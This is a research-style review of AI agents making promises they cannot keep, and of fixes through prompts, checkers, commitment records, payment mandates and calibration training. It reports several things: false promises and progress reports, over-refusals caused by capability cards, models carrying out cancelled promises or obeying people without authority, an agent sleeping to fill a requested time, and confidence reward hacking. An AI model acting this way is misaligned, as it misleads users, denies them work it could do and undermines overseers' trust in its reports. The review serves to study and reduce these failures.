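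The second fix is a "capability card", which adds instructions to the facts. If the agent has a scheduler, the card tells the model to call the scheduling or reminder tool immediately when the user wants something done later, never to promise an action it hasn't scheduled, and to say plainly when no tool can do what the user asks.

For the third fix, the checker reads each reply before it reaches the user. If it finds a failure, the model that wrote the reply must remove the unsupported promise or claim, state what it can't do and, where useful, explain how the user can get the result. The model cannot make new tool calls while rewriting. The checker sent back 29% of the replies the generic assistants wrote without facts about the runtime.

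The table gives results for the generic assistants. Its rates for the card and the rewriting are the rates without any fix plus the changes that Tang and colleagues report.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler | Over-refusals, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts stated | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Flagged replies rewritten | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

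An agent without tools can't over-refuse these requests, because it can't carry out any of them. The card is then nearly as good as rewriting and needs no extra software. The card is a poor choice for an agent with a scheduler. The scheduler can serve about two-thirds of the requests, so for every 100 requests the card prevents between four and five failures but causes about six new refusals of something the agent could have done. Rewriting prevents between 12 and 13 failures and causes fewer than one new refusal. With a memory store, however, rewriting raises over-refusals by five percentage points.

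These wrong refusals are usually less harmful than empty promises, because a user who hears "I can't set reminders" can set a phone alarm, while a user who is falsely promised a reminder has no reason to. But a company that has paid for a scheduler gains little from it if its agent tells customers it doesn't have one.

### Why facts stop helping once there is a scheduler

A paragraph about what the runtime cannot do gives the model a reason to decline. Declining is always right for an agent without tools, and the share of honest refusals there rose from 41.2% to 63.8%. But an agent with a scheduler should respond to most of the requests by calling a tool. The model already has a description of that tool, and the paragraph adds that the agent has no other way to act later, without instructing it to make the call. Some models therefore became more likely to decline without becoming more likely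 to schedule anything. Gemma's over-refusals rose from 9.3% to 18.1%, although Qwen's fell from 15.0% to 10.9%.

The facts also had little room to help on reminder requests, because models with a scheduler failed on just 3% of them without being told the facts, averaged over both roles. Most of their failures came from requests to remember something, which a scheduler can't do. Tang and colleagues write that the facts did not reduce failures on requests the scheduler can't serve, but in their results failures on memory requests fell from 62% to 50%. Small rises elsewhere, such as from 6% to 9% on monitoring requests, offset part of that fall. So "no effect" is accurate for the average but not for memory requests, where the agent still lacked a tool.

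### What vendors tell their models

Tang and colleagues cite no survey for their claim that deployers almost never tell a model whether it will run again. The prompts that vendors use in their own products give the claim mixed support. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the 9 November 2026 version of the system prompt for its Claude chat app. The prompt has several thousand words on products, tone, politics and users' wellbeing, and mentions settings for memory and for searching past chats, but contains nothing on whether Claude can act after its reply ends. However, the published text has no tool definitions, which could supply some of the missing information.

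OpenAI appears to have taken the opposite approach. elifuzz, an unofficial online archive of system prompts, has ChatGPT prompts from December 2025 and March 2026 that include a "critical requirement". It describes the model as "incapable of performing work asynchronously or in the background to deliver later" and forbids it to tell users to wait. Like a capability card, it combines a fact with a prohibition. If the instruction was already in place when ChatGPT kept TechRadar's editor waiting for his spreadsheet, it didn't prevent the false promise.

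A flat statement that the model cannot work in the background can also become wrong. When OpenAI introduced scheduled tasks, Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks*, got ChatGPT to print the instructions for them, which described the scheduler as a tool. If a prompt contains both a scheduling tool and a denial that the model can work in the background, the model has to treat the tool as an exception, because taking the denial literally would mean refusing to set reminders.

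An accurate description of what ChatGPT can do would differ from user to user. OpenAI gives "Let me know when my package is delivered" as an example of a request for a scheduled task, and ChatGPT can handle it by checking the user's Gmail every hour. But hourly checks and tasks that start when an email arrives both require a paid plan. Scheduled tasks don't work in voice chats, and deleting a task's chat pauses the task. No fixed paragraph could cover all this, so the runtime would have to generate a new one for each conversation from the user's plan, settings and active tasks, much as Tang and colleagues generated theirs from four properties of each deployment.

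Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes a related failure, in which the model occasionally ends a turn deep into a long session with "I'll now run X" and no tool call. The guide recommends instructing the model to check its last paragraph before stopping and, if it promises work that hasn't been done, to do that work with tool calls. For false progress reports, it recommends having the model check each claim against a tool result. Anthropic found that this nearly eliminated invented reports in its own tests, though the guide gives no figures.

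Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* repeats the advice about unfinished work and adds that much of the effect comes from the opening statement that the user isn't watching in real time. This fact about the deployment apparently makes the model do more, whereas the facts in the benchmark mostly made small models decline more. Perhaps this is because Tang and colleagues listed limits, while Anthropic's sentence removes a reason to stop and wait for an answer. The drawback is that the model may ask fewer questions about ambiguous requests.

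None of these instructions guarantees that an agent will comply. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* presents a block of rules on payments and records, including one against claiming a check that no tool result supports. It states that the block guides the model but doesn't enforce the rules, so it recommends that a person approve every call to a tool that can move money.

### Objections

Missing information is not the whole cause of empty promises, since a quarter of the replies from generic assistants without tools still failed after the researchers had stated the facts. Memory requests had the highest failure rate. Across both roles, it fell only from 82% to 56%, even though the prompt included the sentence "You do not remember past conversations." The card lowered it to 28%. Part of the cause therefore seems to be the models' tendency to agree to whatever the user asks, which an explicit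 prohibition can partly suppress. The failure rate also depends on the model, as GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies in the same deployment with nothing stated. A defender of the view can answer that most deployers cannot retrain a model but all of them can edit a prompt. That is a good argument for deployers to act first, even if the deployment is not the only cause.

Another objection is that the tools were mock-ups that each returned a fixed result and contacted nobody. Real schedulers reject dates, lose connections and run out of slots. The checker also doesn't compare a reminder's details with the promise, so some replies it counted as sound would have failed a real user. This probably makes the results for agents with tools look too good. It doesn't affect the 45.9% figure, because those agents had no tools.

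The test also stops after one turn, so it can't detect a false progress report like the one TechRadar's editor received only when he asked how the work was going. It can't follow up on clarifying questions either. When the models with a scheduler promised something that required a tool call, they left out the call 16.4% of the time. In more than half of these cases, the reply mainly asked for a detail, such as the time of the reminder. The researchers reasonably set those cases aside, which lowers the rate to 7.6%, but nobody knows how many of the models would have set the reminder once the user answered.

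The checker's false alarms matter more when it runs in a product than when it is used to compare fixes. Every fix was tested with the same checker, so its errors should mostly cancel out. In a product, each false alarm means rewriting an acceptable reply. About three in ten flags were wrong on the benchmark, and about six in seven in the chat logs. On a general-purpose assistant, the checker would therefore interfere mostly with stories and draft emails. It would rarely do so, because the researchers estimate that it would find an empty commitment in only about one logged reply in 600.

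Rewriting has two further problems. The same checker picks out the bad replies and grades the rewritten ones, so a rewrite counts as a success if the detector misses a promise in it. The detector found only 69% of the replies in which the annotators saw a promise, which suggests the true failure rates after rewriting are higher than the table's 3.4% and 2.3%. The checker also runs on a far stronger model than the ones it checks and needs at least two calls for every reply. A company that can afford this might do better to have the stronger model answer the customer.

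The hardest objection to answer is that none of the three fixes reliably makes a model use the tool it has. The card lists the scheduling tools and includes an instruction to call them, yet the share of promises without a call did not fall. Rewriting reduced that share by 5.6 percentage points, but only by removing the promises. The user then learns that there is no reminder, although the agent could have set one. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model itself would have to change. Anthropic describes a similar problem with a tool for messaging the user during a task, which Claude Fable 5 rarely calls unless the system prompt also instructs it to, but in that case Anthropic recommends adding the instruction.

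A check can also send the model back to work, though Tang and colleagues did not test this. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a developer can attach a script that runs whenever the model tries to end its turn and keeps the turn open until a check passes, according to Anthropic. After eight consecutive blocks, the software lets the turn end anyway. A deployer could check promises the same way. If the model promises a reminder but hasn't made the reminder call, the script would return the turn to the model so it can make the call. If the call is still missing after several attempts, the deployer could rewrite the reply instead.

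## The case for written records of promises and authority

Checking replies can stop an agent from making an empty promise, but it does not help the agent keep a sound one that comes due days later. By then the user may have changed the request, a colleague may have cancelled it, or the deployer may have withdrawn a permission the promise relied on. Some researchers therefore want agents to keep a record of their promises, separate from the conversation. Each entry would list the promised action, whom it was promised to, the condition that triggers it and whether the promise is still open. A second record would list what the agent is authorized to promise.

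These are largely the parts of Singh's definition of a commitment, though recent designs often store fewer of them. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) proposes a design for agents that run on small models, in which each entry stores a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or canceled). Ordinary code manages the entries, and the language model only interprets the messages and events they refer to. The entries don't record who each promise was made to, so they can't be used to check whether the person canceling a promise has the right to do so.

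### Why the conversation is a poor substitute

An agent's conversation history is already a kind of record. It contains the promise and any later cancellation, but they are scattered among everything else, so the model has to piece them together again on every turn. The model also has to do this unprompted, because nobody asks about the promise when it becomes relevant.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder it is for a model to recall something without being prompted. In a typical task, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and then writes "I've arrived." A good reply includes a reminder about the cello. The benchmark has 1,265 tasks. In some, the last message also contains an unrelated request. In others, the user has already dealt with the problem, so a reminder would be a false alarm.

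When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about the earlier fact, it answered at least 98% of questions correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Its unprompted reminders fell from over 90%, when the conversation held little besides the fact and the trigger, to under 40% at 100,000 tokens. The model could find the information but often didn't use it. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort did far better, giving 98% of the reminders in short conversations and 93% at 40,000 tokens. But when the user had already solved the problem, it correctly gave no reminder in only 44% of short conversations.

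Most of these tasks involve no promise, since the user never asks for a reminder. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on versions where the user does ask, which are closer to a commitment. On tasks about keeping track of things like the cello, the request raised its success from 57% to 100% in short conversations. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, it succeeded in 81% of cases, but in only 41% if the last message also asked for something else, as is usually the case for an assistant in a busy channel.

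A separate record helps only if it reaches the model at the right time. Memory systems that search for relevant notes did worse than GPT-4.1 given the whole conversation, because a message like "I've arrived" shares no words with the note about a cello that it should bring up. One system that kept important facts permanently in the system prompt raised correct reminders from 55% to 65%, but lowered correct silences from 77% to 55%. This may be because the facts stayed in the prompt after they had stopped mattering.

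### Who may cancel a promise

Even a complete history doesn't settle whether a cancellation is valid. Wei and colleagues call the right to release an agent from a promise "standing". Under their rule, the promisee has standing, and so does anyone authorized by the promisee or by the deployer's policy. A manager who outranks the promisee doesn't automatically have it.

In the room-booking chats, the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room called Maple once an agenda is final. Then the booking is cancelled by Alice, a colleague she has put in charge of the decision, another colleague, her manager or a bot. The cancellation may be direct, a hint, or a second-hand report that Alice no longer needs the room. In other versions, a colleague claims that Maple is closed, or Alice cancels and a colleague tells the assistant to go ahead after all. After either one or twenty more steps of office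 chatter, the assistant receives an automated message that the agenda is final.

The researchers created 1,440 episodes by combining 15 such situations with eight kinds of promise, three wordings, two delays, and a system prompt with or without a policy on cancelling. They used a quarter of the episodes to tune the prompts and the language model that helped with scoring, and report results for six models on the other 1,080.

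Without a policy, smaller models often carried out promises that the promisee had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs after the promisee cancelled directly. It would reply "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday." and then book the room a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same family, never did this, and neither did gpt-6.1-sol. But when a colleague cancelled the promise directly, these larger models dropped it in 89% and 83% of runs, mostly without asking anyone. Those figures include some promises that the models would have dropped even if nobody had cancelled.

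Every model except gpt-6.1-sol also tended to obey a colleague who revived a request the promisee had cancelled, doing so in 67% to 100% of runs. A model that simply obeyed whoever spoke last would behave in much the same way.

Dropping a promise on a colleague's word may not always be a mistake, because in many teams colleagues speak for one another. Wei et al. accept this for managers and exclude from their scores most runs in which a manager cancels without a policy. But the agents could have messaged Alice to ask, and she would have answered.

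### What the record fixes and what the policy fixes

The policy was a paragraph in the system prompt. Only the requester or someone they name may cancel a promise, and managers can't do so by default. The agent should check any other cancellation with the requester, and tell the requester if a delegate cancels. The policy mostly stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong people. After messages from people or bots without the authority to cancel, gpt-6.1-sol dropped 1% of promises without asking, down from 28%. Qwen3.8-27B's rate fell from 64% to 21%, no higher than when nobody had cancelled.

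The policy helped much less when models had failed to track a valid cancellation. With the policy, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out 62% of the promises that the promisee or a delegate had cancelled, compared with 67% without it. For gpt-6-luna, the rate rose from 21% without the policy to 49% with it.

The researchers gave these models accurate records written from the script to find out what information they lacked. When Gemma-4-12B was given a record of the open promise and the person it was made to, the share of cancelled promises it carried out rose from 53% to 74%. The entry still described an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled it. When the researchers added a line recording the cancellation, the rate fell to 32%.

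They then gave five of the models tools to keep such a record themselves, and showed them the record after every message. With no policy, the share of cancelled promises carried out fell from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma and from 21% to zero for gpt-6-luna. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 32% to 24%. But the models also recorded cancellations as valid when they came from people without standing, in 42% to 85% of runs, and then dropped more promises than before. They needed the policy to specify which cancellations to record.

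The table shows how often each model handled the promise correctly. To count as correct, the agent also had to tell the promisee whenever it dropped a promise because a delegate cancelled it or it became impossible.

| Model | Neither | Policy only | Record only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
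| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

All five models did best with both the policy and the record, but only gpt-6-luna's gain over the policy alone is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. gpt-6.1-sol got no record because it never carried out cancelled promises, and it reached 81% with the policy.

Letting a model reason before it replies may provide some of the same benefit as a written record. With reasoning and the policy, Qwen3.5-9B handled 60% of promises correctly, compared with 48% with the policy and a record. Gemma handled 65% correctly, about the same as with a record. Nobody tested reasoning and a record together. Without the policy, reasoning made both models more likely to drop promises when the wrong person told them to, as the record did.

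The experiment also began with an entry already in the record, which the researchers had written for the original promise. The results show that agents can keep an entry up to date, but the experiment doesn't test whether they would create one. A model that makes a promise but fails to call the reminder tool could just as easily fail to record the promise.

### Acting when the promise comes due

An accurate record is of little use if the agent doesn't act on it at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether agents act on time in a simulated week based on Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to study how people remember to do things later. At each of 80 steps, the agent reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity, and decides whether to carry out any actions from a menu that includes decoys. Of the 81 scored tasks, some are due at a set time, such as taking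 asthma medication at 21:00, and others depend on an event. The agent can see some of these events only by checking one of 11 channels, which include a clock and email. Seven tasks carry over to a later day, and 11 updates cancel, change or reschedule tasks during the week.

The main score, F1, penalizes missed tasks and unnecessary actions equally:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due actions the agent took, FP is the number of actions it took that weren't due, and FN is the number of due actions it missed. An agent that completed 50 of the 81 tasks and took 20 wrong actions would score 100/151, or 66%.

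Eight models averaged 60.0% success with no help. When they kept a to-do list of pending tasks, triggers and completion status, the average rose to 62.8% and wrong actions fell from 199 to 134. Six models improved. The other two, GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large, had scored highest without the list and did worse with it. On tasks that carried over to another day, where a list ought to help most, success fell from 44.6% to 37.5%. That is a drop from 25 successes to 21 across seven tasks and eight models, and each model went through the week only once per setup, so the drop may be due to chance.

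The setup with the highest average score, 65.1%, let the agent switch on a periodic nudge to check its channels. (The paper's abstract gives this average as GPT-5.4's score, but GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%.) With more nudging, imposed by the runtime every 30 minutes, the models took 489 wrong actions and the average fell to 57.8%.

Every setup did badly on events the agent had to look for in channels other than the clock, and the best caught only 16.7% of them. A to-do list can include "book the appointment when a slot opens" without prompting the agent to check the booking portal. A promise such as "I'll tell you when your package arrives" has the same weakness. A deployer would do better to have ordinary software detect the event and then start the agent, much as the automated messages did in Wei and colleagues' chats.

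### Limits that other software can check

An agent may lose permission to keep a promise before the promise comes due. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, points out that a deployer may have authorized a scheduled action last week but no longer permit it today. According to the survey, benchmarks rarely test whether an agent can tell that an earlier authorization no longer holds.

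Wei and colleagues' policy was text that the model could ignore. Payment companies are working on limits enforced by software outside the agent. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. A group there, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing standards for purchases by agents.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A digital signature lets others check who signed a document and whether anyone has altered it since. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to arrange, and a closed mandate approves one specific purchase. Each type has a checkout version for the goods and a payment version for the money. The protocol requires ordinary code, never a language model, to verify mandates.

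AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of sneakers that an agent buys while the user is away. The purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One allows a single pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9 from a named shop. The other allows a payment of up to $200.00 to that shop. Both expire after an hour.
2. The user reviews these limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates name the agent's own key, so another agent can't use them. The user can now leave.
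3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop sends back a signed checkout for $199.00.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. Both contain a code computed from the checkout's contents, which would no longer match if anyone changed them.
5. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, checks the amount and the shop against the open payment mandate. If they fit, it issues a payment token.
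6. The shop checks the cart against the open checkout mandate and sends the token to its payment processor, which confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

If the shop had asked for $205, the credential provider would have had to refuse, whatever the agent had told the shop. The shop also makes a commitment, because signing the cart signals that it will supply the goods. The home warranty customer in Utah, by contrast, had only a chatbot's statement that $3,000 was on its way.

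A company could limit its own support agent in a similar way, with a mandate for refunds of up to $100 and a payment system that rejects anything larger. This would block a larger refund, but it would not stop the agent from promising one. The customer might still be able to hold the company to that promise, because the law can bind a company even when its agent only appears to have authority.

### What records and mandates miss

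A record can include a promise that the agent cannot keep. An agent with memory but no scheduler can enter "remind the user about the rent, 9 am, pending" and never run at 9 am. Wei and colleagues' agents always had the tool they needed, so a record only had to preserve the promise's status. A deployer could require every entry to include the scheduled task or ticket that will carry out the promise, and have the software reject entries without one. This would in effect add Tang and colleagues' check to the record.

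Mandates have a different gap because they can express only the limits their designers defined. The protocol's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000 and close to the main stage. A payment mandate can cap the price. But the specification defines only two limits on the checkout, a list of acceptable shops and a list of acceptable items by identifier, and neither covers "close to the main stage". Developers can add new kinds of limit, but each needs a fixed format and a procedure for checking it.

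A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request can make the user come back and confirm. AP2's *Flow Examples* includes an error message for this purpose. This safeguard is sensible, but popular tickets may sell out before the user confirms.

The sneaker purchase has a similar gap. The shop's checkout lists standard shipping and 30-day returns, but the mandates don't limit either. Sneakers bought as a birthday present could arrive a week late even though the order passed every check.

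The agent also drafts the mandates, and the specification does not cover how the agent determines what the user wants. If the agent enters the wrong size and the user approves without reading closely, the signatures will prove that the user approved the wrong shoes. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that a dispute depends on what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. In this case, the mandates would support the shop's side on all three points.

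The mandates work because several parties have to check them before any money moves. But most of the promises in the recorded cases were not payments, and no one has to check an agent's message before a customer reads it and relies on it.

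## The case for training agents to predict their own success

A coding agent that promises to fix a bug by tonight may have every tool it needs and full authority to change the code, and still fail because the bug is too hard for it. A list of the agent's tools and permissions can't predict this failure. Some researchers study whether agents can estimate their own chance of success, and whether training can improve the estimate. This matters because, as Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) explain in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, one has to know when not to act if failure has serious consequences.

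In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly, and called the estimate P(IK), for "probability that I know". *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends this to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed" at a task. Success at a task is harder to predict than a correct answer, because a task can go wrong at any of dozens of steps.

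### How to grade an estimate

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. An agent that gives each of ten jobs an 80% chance of success and finishes five is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Researchers often report the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they group estimates of similar size, find the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the same agent gives ten other jobs a 40% chance and finishes four, the gap in that group is zero and the agent's ECE across all twenty jobs is 0.15.

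Discrimination is an agent's ability to give higher ratings to the jobs it will finish than to the jobs it won't. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success was rated higher than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose an agent finishes two jobs that it rated 90% and 60%, and fails at two that it rated 70% and 50%. Each success can be paired with each failure, which makes four pairs. The success has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with an average of 0.5 for random guessing.

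An agent can be good at calibration but bad at telling which jobs it is more likely to finish, or the reverse. If it gives every job a 50% chance and finishes half, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone choose between jobs. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how models assess themselves. It distinguishes between these two skills and reports that studies still disagree about how good models' confidence judgments are.

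The Brier score reflects both. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated chance and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. A stated chance of 90% scores 0.01 if the job succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

An agent cannot improve its expected score by shading its estimate. Suppose the true chance is 60%:

- Stating 60% gives an average score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.
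- Stating 90% gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and it is what makes the Brier score suitable for training.

### Deciding whether to accept a job

Suppose a job pays 10 if the agent does it and costs 30 if the agent accepts and then fails. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain from accepting is

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

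The expected gain is positive only when p is above 75%. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 90% expects to gain 6. If the true chance is 60%, it loses 6 on average, even though it reasoned correctly from its estimate.

Better calibration alone would stop the losses but wouldn't produce a gain. An agent that knew it would finish 60% of such jobs, but not which ones, would have to decline them all. Suppose half the jobs have a 95% chance of success and the other half 25%. An agent that could tell them apart would accept only the jobs with a 95% chance and gain 8 on each, on average.

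Barkan and colleagues tested a similar decision. They offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The researchers warned in the prompt that some contracts were very hard and advised declining any that the model wasn't confident about. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation. On average, a model could do half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing, while accepting only those it could do would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

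By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it became more cautious without getting better at distinguishing jobs it could complete from jobs it couldn't. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted and roughly broke even. Every model still overestimated its chances of success after repeated failures.

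The researchers also checked whether the models' decisions followed from their estimates. For each model, they looked for a confidence threshold above which it accepted and below which it declined, allowing the threshold to vary with the money it had made so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions, and the models were somewhat averse to risk. Their bad decisions therefore came mainly from inflated estimates, which is the best evidence for targeting the estimate in training.

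The contracts may have made the choice look easier than it usually is, because almost all of them used tasks that either every tested model could do or every tested model had failed. Real jobs include many tasks in between.

### Estimates before and during the work

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task while making its estimate. All of the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models did better on both measures, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

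Another experiment used 499 real software issues, each with a limit of 70 tool calls. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the issue. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as models became familiar with the code. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and it was the weakest at the task. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

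Kaddour and colleagues tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One agent attempted each task, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success before it started, partway through and after it produced a fix.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
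| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterward, although the agents making them had seen less. The researchers suspect that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance.

An agent makes a promise before it does the work, so its estimate at that point matters most. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged a 99% chance of success. In the job that pays 10 for success and costs 30 for failure, an agent acting on that figure would expect to gain 9.6 per attempt, but with a true success rate of 22% it would lose an average of 21.2.

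Confidence fell partway through 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, and it fell by about as much when the work was going to succeed as when it was going to fail. Barkan and colleagues had found that confidence rose in the Sonnet models. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while the other study asked a separate agent reading its progress. Claude's change in confidence did not reliably show which jobs would fail in either study, so an agent could not have used it to warn a customer in time.

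Calibration improved somewhat when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before rating a finished fix. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But GPT lowered its ratings for good and bad fixes alike, and a statistical correction of its original ratings worked better. Claude and Gemini lowered their ratings more for bad fixes than for good ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

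### Recognizing that a job needs a tool

Before an agent can estimate its chance of success, it has to work out what the job requires. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 18 models with 1,076 tasks. Some tasks, such as finding today's weather, needed outside tools throughout. Others, such as translation, needed none, and the rest needed them only for some parts. The study first asked each model which tools a task required, without letting it do the task, then let it work freely and recorded which tools it used.

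Each list of tools received a score for its overlap with the correct list, so naming one right tool and one unnecessary tool scored 50%. On tasks that needed tools throughout, every model scored above 96% for naming them. On tasks that needed none, only an empty list counted as correct, and scores ranged from 8% to 94%. Models often listed a tool just because one was available.

Models that named the right tools did not always use them. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B named the right tools but did not use the right ones in 44% of the tasks that depended on tools. With reasoning, this fell to 4%. In tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 correctly answered that none was necessary 94% of the time, but it completed only 59% of them without using any.

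The gap resembles the one behind unanchored promises, where a model has a scheduler but doesn't call it. Better self-assessment would not close the gap unless the model also acted on it. Every task came with the tools it required, so the high scores don't show that a model would notice a missing scheduler.

### Predicting a delivery time

An agent that promises to deliver by a certain time also has to estimate how long the job will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains why this is difficult for a language model. The same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on one chip and 20 on another, and the model can't tell from the text which chip it is running on. Across 68 short tasks, GPT-5's typical estimate was six times too long and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too long. On a handful of longer agent tasks, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten.

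Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested more recent models on 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects. They asked each agent how long it would need for a task, then timed a separate run with no time limit. In other runs, they asked the agent to work for a set period, between about a minute and 60 hours.

| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical forecast error | Runs within 5% of a requested time |
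|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 times | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 times | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 times | 4% |

Most forecasts were too long, which is the safer mistake for a delivery promise. But an agent that promised to finish by its forecast time would still have been late on roughly a third of jobs with Astra or Fable, and on about a sixth with Sol. Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual time for both short and long jobs, so a deployer could remove much of the bias by dividing them by three, though the error would still vary from job to job.

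Astra's ability to work for a requested time did not make it good at forecasting. It could check a clock while it worked, and in 14 of 158 runs it appeared to finish and then slept to fill the time. An agent can therefore keep a promise to "spend an hour on this" in a way the user did not intend.

Access to a clock also explains why agents can report how long a finished job took. Sol's estimates were typically within 7% of the actual time when it could see timestamps, but were off by a factor of five when it couldn't. Garikaparthi doubts that timestamps can solve the underlying problem, but they nearly solved it for finished work.

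Agents also need to notice when a job has become impossible. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to five models, pausing after each turn. At each pause, the model had to give a range for the tokens, money or other resources the rest of the job would use, or declare the job impossible. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, software repairs and managing a warehouse.

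In every combination of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining work more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the job as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. These results are compatible with the overlong forecasts in *AgentTime*, because a model can expect too few steps and still allow too many minutes for each.

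Stopping a run at the first "impossible" warning would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues count the benefit as saved computing, but an early warning may also give a promisee time to make other arrangements.

### How training on outcomes works

Developers commonly train reasoning models by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident wrong answer gets the same reward as a hesitant one, so the model has no incentive to learn the difference. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence along with the answer, and added a Brier term to the reward to penalize confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones.

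That method grades single answers. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applies the idea to whole jobs, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in text-based household tasks, adventure games and online shopping. The training on live household tasks worked as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At each step, it outputs an action and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the attempt will eventually succeed.
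2. When an attempt ends, its outcome becomes the label for every step in it.
3. Each step earns 1 − (c − y)² for its confidence. In a failed attempt, a confidence of 80% earns 0.36 and one of 20% earns 0.96.
4. The training compares each attempt's success and confidence rewards with the average of the six, and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely.

Training must reward success as well as accurate confidence, because otherwise an agent could fail on purpose, predict failure with certainty and get the full reward. With both rewards, a perfectly predicted failure earns 1 and a perfectly predicted success earns 2. Combined rewards still need care. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets, in which a model exploits the confidence part of the reward in ways its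 designers did not intend.

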